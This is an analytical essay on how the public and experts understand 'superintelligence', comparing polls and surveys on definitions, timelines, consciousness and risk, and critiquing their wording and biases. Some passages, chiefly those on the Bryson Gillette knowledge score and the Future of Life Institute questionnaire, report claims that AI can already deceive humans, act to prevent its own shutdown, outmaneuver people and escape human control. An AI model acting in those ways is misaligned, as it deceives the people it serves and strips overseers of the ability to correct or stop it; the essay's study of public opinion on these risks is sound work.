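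People can also give dates in an illogical order when the terms are defined. The Sentience Institute points out that in December 2023, forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website where each question has its own criteria, put superintelligence about four years before AGI. It also notes that Metaculus's test for human-level AI was easier than its test for AGI, so the website's order differed from the public's. Forecasters were answering separate questions with inconsistent criteria. Illogical dates are therefore weak evidence that the people who gave them were confused about the words.

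In the mid-2023 AIMS survey, Americans who expected human-level AI and superintelligence did not, as a group, put superintelligence noticeably further away. If most of them had been thinking of something like Bostrom's definition and had also expected slow progress beyond the human level, the two median forecasts would probably have been further apart. Many of them seem to have had a different definition in mind, expected faster progress, or both, but the survey can't show which.

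The same questionnaire included a plainer question, which Pauketat and colleagues took from an April 2023 YouGov poll. It asked how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people", and respondents could also answer that it already was. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that people think future AIs will be more intelligent than humans, but their total for "likely" includes the people who chose "already". Someone who thought the chatbots of 2023 were already more intelligent than people presumably took "intelligent" to mean something like knowing a lot of facts or answering quickly, which is much less than outperforming people in virtually all domains. It would be useful to know how many respondents had this weaker meaning in mind.

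### Describing AI to a friend

Open questions come closer to what people picture. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in the UK several years before ChatGPT, using an online panel that the market research firm GfK managed for the BBC. About 85% said they had heard of AI. Before defining the term, the survey asked this group, "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence (AI) to a friend?"

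Of the 622 people who answered, 42% gave a definition that Cave and colleagues considered plausible, in which computers or other machines do something like thinking, learning or making decisions. This was better than they had expected. A quarter of the answers (156) mentioned robots.

Both figures count only people who answered the question. Roughly 900 people had heard of AI, and nearly a third of them did not answer. As a share of everyone surveyed, plausible definitions come to only about 24% and mentions of robots to about 14%. If the people who skipped the question knew less about AI than those who answered, which seems likely, 42% overstates how well the public understood the term.

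People who mention robots also don't necessarily believe that AI means robots. The answer "robots that can learn", for example, would name both a robot and a cognitive ability. Cave and colleagues consider robots a less accurate description of AI, because many robots are not very intelligent and AI does not need to act physically. They find the confusion understandable, since the two fields overlap and films often give AI a body. But they worry that people who picture a body may think about armed robots when the more immediate problem is a biased algorithm.

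Some people responded with a feeling instead of a description. About 12% of the answers included a hope or a fear, and 36 were short expressions of anxiety, such as "scary" or "creepy". These respondents may have known more about AI than they wrote, but when asked to tell a friend what it is, they mentioned their anxiety first. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, too few to say much about its influence.

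Later in the survey, after defining AI, Cave and colleagues showed people eight statements about its possible effects. The statement closest to superintelligence was that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". Of those surveyed, 44% had heard this idea before, in the media or in conversation. When rating its likelihood on a ten-point scale, 30% chose one of the top three scores and 16% chose one of the bottom three. Far more people were worried about it than excited, by 45% to 7%.

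This shows that the idea of machines overtaking people was already familiar in Britain before the current generation of chatbots. But "powerful" is ambiguous. A computer could be better than people at every kind of thinking without having power over anyone, and a respondent might also have taken the statement to be about faster processors. Cave and colleagues labelled the statement "Uprising", but it does not mention a revolt, and the percentages don't show how many respondents imagined one.

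### Chatbots, robots and the missing trend

For *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026), Pew Research Center asked US adults on 17–23 February 2026 what type of technology first came to mind when they thought about AI, then sorted their answers into categories. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction accounted for 8%, images and videos for 7%, and generative AI and large language models for 6%. Another 4% expressed a negative view of AI instead of naming a technology.

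Even chatbots were the first thought of fewer than a third of Americans. The categories that reached 3% add up to only 61%, so people's associations were quite scattered. The question also asked for a technology, which favours products people have seen or used, so someone who believes AI will one day become a kind of god could still answer "ChatGPT".

Researchers at Stanford University and the company BetterUp tried to get at less obvious ideas about AI by asking people for comparisons (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *From tools to thieves*). They recruited 12,933 Americans through the survey platform Prolific, about a thousand a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants completed a sentence beginning "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers told them that there were no wrong answers and that the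 aim was to learn how people were thinking, not to test their knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The most popular were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). An assistant and a robot accounted for 8% each. About one answer in ten fitted none of the 20.

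Put next to each other, the three surveys seem to show robots fading from people's minds as chatbots took over.

| Survey | What people had to supply | Whose answers count | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, UK, before ChatGPT | A description of AI for a friend | The 622 who answered | 25% |
| Cheng and colleagues, US, 2023–24 | A metaphor for how AI works | 11,790 valid metaphors | 8% |
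| Pew Research Center, US, February 2026 | The first technology that comes to mind | All US adults | 8%, including science fiction |

The story is plausible, but these figures can't establish it. They come from two countries and from different questions. Someone describing AI to a friend can mention robots along with several other things, while someone naming the first technology that comes to mind has to choose one. The British percentage also leaves out everyone who skipped the question. Any of these differences could lower the share for robots even if nobody changed their mind. For the same reason, the two American figures of 8% don't show that opinion didn't change between 2024 and 2026.

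To measure a trend, researchers have to ask the same population the same question more than once. Cheng and colleagues did this in twelve monthly samples, and found that the share of metaphors comparing AI to a robot rose while Americans were getting used to chatbots, with a correlation of 0.72 between that share and time. The correlation shows how steadily the share rose, not by how much, and twelve samples are not many. But this is the only like-for-like comparison of the three, and it points in the opposite direction from the trend the table suggests.

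### Gods, friends and calculators

Nerlich suggested that the meaning of "superintelligence" was drifting back towards the divine. In the metaphor study, only 141 people, about 1%, compared AI to a god, though the share grew over time. Including genies, wizards, fortune tellers and figures from folklore raises the total to about 6%. Nearly a third compared AI to tools, search engines, computers or libraries.

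This evidence is about "AI", and people might choose a god more often if asked about superintelligence. A metaphor also describes only some features of a thing, so two answers that both count as "god" can mean different things. One respondent chose a god because "It knows everything", which is a claim about knowledge, not worship or omnipotence. Another described a deity with the data to make large decisions but without the empathy to make fair ones, which is closer to a warning about bureaucracy.

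Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like the metaphors made AI sound. For each answer, a language model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". By this measure, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the study. People compared AI more often with teachers, friends and assistants, and less often with computers and search engines. A separate score, based on how close each metaphor's meaning was to words for warmth, rose by 41%.

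The change may show only that people had started using chatbots, which converse, and had stopped thinking of AI as software that processes data. It doesn't establish that a third more people came to believe that AI has a mind. People who compare AI to a teacher tend to be counted as treating it like a person, even if they mean only that it answers questions, because "He is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "It is a teacher".

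Cheng and colleagues calculated a score for competence in the same way as the one for warmth, and it fell by 8% over the same months. The public's metaphors were moving away from the researchers' emphasis on performance, towards an AI that was friendlier and slightly less able, while the models were improving. Perhaps people who used chatbots noticed their mistakes. The word "friend" may also score lower than "computer" on a list of words about competence, whatever the person thought of the technology.

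In the 2023 questionnaire, Pauketat and colleagues asked people more directly whether they attribute feelings to AI. Respondents rated how far current large language models had each of 14 capacities. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. One group contained thinking analytically, being rational and being friendly to humans. Another contained seeking power and having goals and motives of one's own. Emotions and feelings formed a separate group.

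People who rated chatbots highly for reasoning did not necessarily rate them highly for emotion. To that extent, the public separated intelligence from feeling much as the written definitions of superintelligence do, at least for systems people could try themselves. Self-awareness was linked about equally, and not very strongly, to the group of traits that included reasoning and the group that included power and goals, so respondents seem not to have had a settled idea of where it belongs.

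## Polls that tell people what superintelligence is

Most pollsters who ask about superintelligence describe it first, so everyone in a given poll has at least read the same description before answering. But the descriptions and the questions that follow differ from poll to poll.

### Four descriptions

The earliest of these polls, Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), used the term "AI singularity" instead of "superintelligence". The pollsters surveyed 2,203 US adults online. They defined AGI as a machine's ability to perform any task a human can, and the singularity as "the point at which artificial general intelligence exceeds human intelligence". After reading these definitions, 12% of respondents said they had heard a lot about the singularity, 29% some, 27% not much and 32% nothing at all. These figures may overstate how many people knew the term, because someone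 who had seen a film about a machine outsmarting people could recognise the idea from the definition and answer "some".

The pollsters then asked about a list of things existing AI tools could achieve, which included the singularity, sentience and posing an existential threat to humans. A respondent new to the subject could easily have concluded that the three go together, although researchers' definitions of superintelligence don't require consciousness or danger.

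A year later, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report on US polling by Public First, described a superintelligent AI as one "significantly more intelligent than any human". In the poll, 23% of Americans thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% said they had not known that many leading AI labs were trying. Asked what would happen if one were created within thirty years, 47% thought it likely that the AI would seek power for itself and 40% that it would try to destroy human civilisation. About 30% expected economic growth to accelerate radically, and 18% expected an end to war.

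Respondents may not have seen the whole description. Dupont and colleagues give it in their commentary, but the question they print about consequences refers only to "a highly advanced super-intelligent AI". If that was all people read, they had to work out much of what it meant for themselves.

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, published a more detailed poll in October 2025. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for it between 29 September and 5 October. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) uses the term "Superhuman AI" for systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

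In September 2026 the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent AI". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) gives the definition as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

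| Poll | Breadth | Comparison group | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, April 2023 | Not stated, though AGI covers any human task | "Human intelligence" | Any lead |
| Public First, May 2024 | Not stated | Any human | "Significantly" |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best human performance | "Significantly" |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Nearly everything | Humans | Any lead |

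The Future of Life Institute's wording is the closest to the research definitions. It is as broad as Bostrom's 2014 definition and uses the same comparison group as his 1998 one. A system that beat the best experts at nearly every task by a modest margin would count as superintelligent in the 2026 poll but probably not in the 2025 one. Genewein and colleagues require a machine to beat large groups of experts working together, but none of the four descriptions does.

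Public First's description has a less obvious gap, because it leaves people to decide what "intelligent" means. In the same survey, over 40% thought a machine without emotions could not be as smart as a person. They would presumably expect an AI "significantly more intelligent than any human" to have feelings, so a pollster can supply a definition and still get answers about a conscious machine. Public First also tried to quantify the margin by asking when AI would reach at least ten times the human level. About half the public expected this by the end of the 2040s, but 28% thought an AI as smart as a human already existed, so respondents evidently had different ideas of what the human level is.

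Bryson Gillette's 2025 and 2026 polls asked different questions of different groups, so the six-point difference between them does not necessarily mean that opposition fell. In 2025, 64% of adults were unwilling to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions, including people who would accept development once it was safe. In 2026, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, though some may object mainly to companies being in charge.

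### Inside the Future of Life Institute questionnaire

Respondents to the 2025 poll read much more than a definition. After it came six examples of what superhuman AI could do:

- make scientific discoveries far beyond human researchers
- invent technologies in several fields
- plan well enough to "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations"
- improve itself and design better AI systems
- solve mathematical and philosophical problems that have defeated people for centuries
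- coordinate complex global systems, such as shipping, better than human-led institutions

Examples like these are useful because "virtually all cognitive tasks" is hard to picture, but they also add to the definition. Someone who learned the term from this questionnaire would think self-improvement is part of it, though most researchers' definitions would include a superintelligence that never improved itself. "Outmaneuver" also suggests a contest with people, which "plan better than" would not.

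Respondents next read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build such systems, and that many AI researchers believe the step from "Expert-level AI" could happen rapidly, "potentially within months or even weeks". This is a forecast about an intelligence explosion, and the questionnaire included no forecast from researchers who expect a slower transition. The text ended more evenly, with proponents promising "enormous benefits" and critics warning of "extreme risks".

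One result suggests that respondents did not simply accept everything they read. According to Bryson Gillette, few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although they had just read that many researchers considered it possible. Their forecasts fit this view. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The AIMS survey, which did not define "superintelligence", had a similar median forecast of five years, but it was two years older and its median excluded people who answered "never".

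The forecast could still have affected answers about risk, because someone who doubts that the change will take weeks can be alarmed to learn that researchers think it might.

Respondents answered the same questions about expert-level AI, which the pollsters described as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The other polls don't allow this comparison between expert-level AI and superintelligence.

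| What should happen | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Never, or not until it is safe and controllable | 57% | 64% |

The rise from 17% to 30% is the best evidence in these polls that the public distinguishes between a machine that equals experts and one that far exceeds them. But the two descriptions differed in more than capability. The one for expert-level AI referred to "significant risks" rather than "extreme" ones, and did not mention self-improvement or a transition within weeks.

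About a third of respondents chose the middle position on superhuman AI, which was to wait for confirmation of safety. These people may disagree a great deal. One might expect confirmation next year, while another might think it impossible and so, in effect, favour a permanent ban.

The institute also reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Those people chose the answer that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible". Another option, development through normal business processes, arguably describes the status quo better. Bryson Gillette reports that 16% chose one of these two answers for superhuman AI. That is still a small minority, but about three times the 5% in the institute's headline.

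### The knowledge score

Bryson Gillette divided respondents into three groups by how many of 16 questions about current AI they answered correctly. In the highest-scoring group, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of the middle group and 48% of the lowest. The firm concludes that people who know more about AI are more likely to recognise its risks and to support strong regulation.

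This depends on what counted as knowledge. Some questions were uncontroversial, such as whether AI can recommend films. Others asked whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can already act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer to both was yes. Those answers were defensible, but people who had followed the arguments about AI risk were more likely to know them. The score therefore partly measures exposure to the arguments it is supposed to explain. Age and education could also account for some of the gap. Nearly half of the high-scoring group were 55 or older and more than half had degrees, while the low-scoring group was younger and 78% had no degree.

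Measuring knowledge by self-rating or occupation instead of test score gives a different result. Unrestricted development had the support of 46% of people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert and 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning, compared with 39% of the low-scoring group. The test may be the better guide, since people overrate themselves, but the institute's summary reports only the pattern by score.

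The question's wording may also have widened the gap. Respondents rated each risk on a scale from "very good" to "very bad" as a reason *not* to develop the technology. A hurried reader who thinks human extinction would be very bad might well tick "very bad" and be counted as holding the opposite view. Across the whole sample, 23% rated extinction a bad reason. Some of them no doubt considered extinction far-fetched, but others probably misread the scale.

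The questions about benefits provide a rough check, since they contained no "not". On average, the high group was 8 points more likely than the low group to call a benefit a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 25 points more likely to call a risk a good reason not to. The larger gap on risks could reflect a real difference in concern, confusion over the "not", or both. The low group had only about 300 people, but the 31-point gap on extinction is far too large to be chance.

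These figures don't measure how many people expect extinction, because a person can see extinction as a good reason for caution while thinking it very unlikely. When Public First asked about probability, 22% of respondents said there was a more than 10% chance that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity within a hundred years.

### Agreeing with both sides

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research, lists acquiescence as a common survey bias, meaning that respondents may agree with a statement regardless of what they think. The AIMS survey makes it possible to estimate this bias in answers about AI policy, because it included a statement and its reverse. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people rated "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of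 "support", both on a seven-point scale.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported such regulation, and 37% opposed it when asked the other way round. These add up to 108%, so if both percentages cover the same people, at least 8% agreed with both statements. The overlap could be as high as 37%, if everyone who opposed the regulation also supported it. That means between 34% and 63% supported it without also opposing it.

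That range is wide, and its lower end is half the headline figure, so acquiescence makes it hard to say whether a majority wants regulation to slow AI down. But consistent supporters outnumber consistent opponents by 34 points whatever the size of the overlap, because anyone who agreed with both statements counts in neither group.

Researchers often deal with acquiescence by reversing the score on the negative statement, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and then averaging the scores. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* does this with three AIMS statements about slowing AI, two in favour and one against. This only partly corrects the problem, because a person who answered 6 to all three would score 6, 6 and 2, an average of about 4.7, still above the neutral 4.

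The AIMS statements closest to superintelligence had no such check. Among respondents, 63% supported banning the development of AGI "smarter than humans", and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human systems. Both statements began "I support", so someone who agreed with every statement would count as a firm supporter of both bans.

The Future of Life Institute poll shows signs of the same problem. Most respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. The subgroup of AI and machine learning workers was probably small. Across the whole sample, 73% backed "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% backed an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. Those two positions are easier to reconcile, but respondents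 never had to choose between them.

Public First used a question format that encourages agreement less. For each policy, people could say that it should happen now, that it was a bad idea, or that it was unnecessary but might be needed later. Only 22% wanted a ban on new AI research now, and 35% called it a bad idea. This ban was much broader than the one in the AIMS survey, so the difference isn't all due to format. The result does show that Americans won't agree to just any restriction on AI.

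Bundling policies together can also raise support. In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Voters who wanted the pause but not the prohibition had to accept or reject both, and the result doesn't show how many of them accepted.

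### Sponsors, and the case for definitions

The organisations behind these polls often have an interest in the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its article on the poll calls the findings "a clear mandate" for strong oversight. The AI Policy Institute also polls frequently. Its *New Polling* (2026) reports that voters in contested Senate races are more worried about AI's risks than excited about its growth, and quotes the president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, who uses the results to argue that "we need AI legislation now".

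A sponsor can influence a poll without making anything up, by choosing which abilities to list, which researchers to cite and which percentage to put first. The Future of Life Institute deserves credit for publishing its descriptions in full, so that others can judge them, and for encouraging independent researchers to do further studies.

Sponsors on the other side have not found the public keen on superintelligence either. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, wrote the foreword to Public First's report. He wants the US to lead in AI and complains that the media regularly vilify the technology. Yet the survey found that fewer than a quarter of Americans favoured trying to build a superintelligence. The institute's wording is therefore unlikely to have created the opposition, though it may well have added to it.

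The sponsor's outlook probably matters more in the choice of which trade-offs to ask about. Public First made respondents choose between keeping the US at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if a country like China took the lead, and 43% chose the frontier while 35% chose responsibility. That question was about AI in general, but an advocate of a ban on superintelligence has little reason to ask a similar one.

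Pollsters can argue that without definitions they would be measuring noise, and some evidence supports them. A third of Morning Consult's respondents had heard nothing about the singularity, even after reading a description of it, and only 32% of Public First's said they could confidently explain how modern AI models work. A legislator who wants to know whether voters would accept a particular ban needs their opinion of that ban, not of whatever the word "superintelligence" brings to mind.

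This is a good argument for supplying a definition when the question is about policy, but not for treating the answers as evidence of what the public already means by "superintelligence". It also doesn't justify everything in the 2025 questionnaire, since people could have understood the term without the mention of months or weeks. A pollster could measure the effect of the description by giving it to a random half of the sample and only the word to the other half. If the answers barely differed, objections to the wording would be much weaker.

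### Polls that never named superintelligence

In autumn 2026, after a run of incidents with AI agents and weeks before the US midterm elections, several national polls found widespread alarm about AI. The questions they report were not about superintelligence, so these polls are not evidence of how the public understands it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems" could threaten human survival. That phrase could cover superintelligence, but also a weaker system that helped someone make a biological weapon. In another question, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so, which suggests that many people were thinking of misuse of this kind. The 33% may not have had superintelligence in mind either,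 since an agent can do harm on its own without being better than people at nearly everything.

The same difficulty applies to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from 18 September in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They also wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Someone who wants to slow down "AI" could still want to stop superintelligence, so this result doesn't contradict Bryson Gillette's finding that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed.

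Coverage of the poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC shows how the two subjects get mixed. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press story, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The story follows the first figure with a paragraph on the risk that powerful models could evade human control and hurt humanity, so a reader could easily take the 64% as public opinion on that risk.

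But people had other reasons for thinking AI was moving too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota interviewed for the story, put job losses first, including his own, and pictured self-driving lorries on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*. He would answer the poll "too fast", and the percentage would not show whether he was worried about losing his job or about killer robots.

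Advocates and reporters have themselves mixed polls about superintelligence with polls about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute presents its findings on superhuman AI alongside a YouGov poll in which 37% were concerned that "AI" could end the human race, and a Quinnipiac poll in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate "AI". Common Dreams goes further in its story on the proposed ban, calling the 68% support consistent with surveys in which most voters object to AI data centres near them. That objection may have more to do with electricity bills than with superintelligence.

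## Where experts and the public answer the same questions

Comparing a public poll with a researcher's written definition can make the gap between experts and the public look larger or smaller than it is, because the two are different kinds of evidence. A few researchers have made a fairer comparison by asking both groups the same questions, or similar ones, about AI timelines, consciousness, risks and benefits. None of these questions was about the meaning of "superintelligence", so the answers are only indirect evidence of how differently the two groups picture advanced AI.

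### Who expects it sooner

In the older surveys, the public expected advanced AI much sooner than experts did. The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI experts and readers of a news article about AI when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives the medians as 2061 for the experts and 2039 for the readers. It also reports a survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which the median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, then ten years away. Zhang and Dafoe compared this with a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061.

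But Zhang and Dafoe's two groups answered different questions. The Americans read about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, while the researchers had a stricter definition, under which machines are better than all humans at all tasks.

Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap. They thought the gap was too large, and they had found similarly early dates in a 2017 pilot that they said used the researchers' definition. But the definition they quote from the pilot describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much lower standard.

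The size of the gap is not a strong argument either, because small changes in wording can move experts' dates by decades. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The two sound almost identical, but in 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. That 69-year difference is about three times Walsh's 22-year gap.

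The best source for current forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as carefully chosen. LEAP also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

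That is 11 years earlier than 2061, but the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't happen this century. If the median answers can be combined this way, including that chance moves the point at which AGI becomes more likely than not to roughly 2057. The definition also differs. The article's main text requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional at most tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while a footnote requires it to beat the top human performance.

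Comparisons over time give better evidence that experts have changed their estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five types of expert and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. It also warns that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. Experts have therefore moved toward the public's old dates, though the median LEAP expert still gives a later date than Walsh's readers did.

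On more specific questions, the public now expects slower progress than experts do. In the same LEAP round, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares experts and the public across LEAP's questions and finds that their forecasts about capabilities agree only 9% of the time. Where they differ, the public expects slower progress in 71% of cases. Mathematics is one exception. The public gave AI a better chance than experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of very hard problems.

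AI company employees expect even more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published the study. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Anthropic's staff know what unreleased models can do, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress.

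The questions put to the public have changed since 2018, so the change in answers doesn't necessarily show that the public has become more sceptical. The early public dates were for broad ideas such as "high-level machine intelligence" or, in the AIMS survey, an undefined "artificial superintelligence". The late ones are for measurable tasks. The same person could easily think that "superintelligence" is five years away and that an AI able to do a full day's programming is ten years away.

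### Why the same date can mean different things

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive depends on how capable a person thinks AI must be to qualify and how fast they think it is improving. Suppose one person places superintelligence 20 steps beyond today's AI and expects one step a year, while another places it 60 steps away and expects three a year. Both will say "twenty years", although the second is imagining a far more capable machine. If the first person came to expect faster progress, their forecasts would differ, but their ideas of superintelligence would be no further apart than before.

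Some LEAP questions ask people to predict what other panellists will say. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses one about how fast AI will have progressed by 2030. The published report presented the answers as the probability of "rapid" progress, but respondents had estimated what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone could answer 25% because they expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly.

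Similarly, the 2026 question on AGI asks whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so respondents have to forecast their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology. The question is about AGI rather than superintelligence, although Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* treated the two as the same thing when it covered LEAP's earlier results.

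### Whether AI will have experiences

Consciousness is the added trait with the best matched data on experts and the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 US adults chosen to be nationally representative. Both groups read a definition under which a system has "subjective experience" if there is a single point of view from which it experiences the world. That covers what it perceives as well as feelings such as pleasure and pain.

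| Chance that an AI system will have subjective experience | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Researchers and the public made very similar forecasts. Some respondents had to name the year when the chance of AI systems having experiences would reach 50%, without the option of answering "never", and the median answer was 2050 in both groups. Opinions varied widely within each group, however. Among researchers, the average estimate of the chance for 2024 was about 12%, while the median was 1%, so a minority must have thought it quite possible that AI systems already had experiences.

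The public and researchers gave similar dates, but they disagreed about what an AI would need subjective experience to do. Dreksler and colleagues asked which jobs and tasks an AI could do at a human level without it. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the capabilities on the list.

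The Public First poll suggested that people who believe superintelligence would require consciousness can accept a definition of it and still picture a conscious machine. They are adding a belief about how minds work, not confusing the definition with science fiction. Many researchers reject that belief, but nobody has disproved it. People who hold it and also think AI could never have experiences have to conclude that superintelligence is impossible.

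### What Germans expect from AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about a wider range of traits. They gave 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years. Both groups rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how good or bad it would be if it came true. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. For likelihood, −100 means "will not happen" and +100 means "will happen".

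| In ten years, AI ... | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +25 | +30 | 5 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 | 24 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | 41 |
| is omniscient | −55 | −15 | 41 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | 42 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 56 |

On average, both groups leaned towards thinking that AI will not destroy humanity within ten years, but the experts were much more confident. The numbers are averages on a rating scale, not probabilities, so the public's −20 does not mean that people see a 40% chance of extinction.

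Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so each expert average comes from about 25 people. Given how much the ratings varied overall, the margin of error on the difference for a single statement is roughly 28 points. The differences on consciousness, omniscience, control and extinction are larger than that, but the two on ability and intelligence are not. The clearest disagreement in this study is therefore over whether AI will be conscious or omniscient, or will escape control. There is much less evidence that the groups disagree about whether it will outperform people.

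Uncertainty may explain some of the difference. The public's average ratings were closer to the middle than the experts', including on positive statements. For example, the experts gave "improves our health" +69 and the public gave it +20. The scale had no neutral point, so people who had no idea could only choose something near the centre, which pulls the average for an unlikely event upwards. The same average of −20 could come from a group that knew nothing about AI or from one that took extinction fairly seriously.

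The ratings of how bad extinction would be look odd for a similar reason. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative about AI destroying humanity, but in their own data the experts were more negative, averaging −81 compared with −43 for the public. Ordinary Germans are unlikely to consider the end of humanity only moderately bad. More likely, some rated AI in general or answered without much thought.

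The expert group was also loosely defined. Brauner and colleagues recruited through their own networks and by emailing researchers, and 77 of the 119 experts were in Germany. Fewer than half called themselves an expert or a recognised authority, and the rest chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge". The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the matched statements were not quite identical.

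### Is the public wrong?

When experts and the public disagree about AI, they may mean different things by a word, expect different things to happen, or agree on both and want different things. The kind of disagreement determines whether the common view is right that experts understand AI and the public, misled by films, does not.

The disagreement about therapists is partly about what "a good therapist" means. An AI without feelings could in principle be a good therapist if that means improving patients' health, but not if it means caring about them, however well they do. Researchers using the first definition and members of the public using the second can give opposite answers and both be right.

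Disagreements about how fast AI will improve are factual, and the public has done badly on some of them, mainly by expecting too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it by less, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the spring 2026 LEAP round, the public's median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would manage software tasks of up to three hours with 80% success. The testing organisation METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

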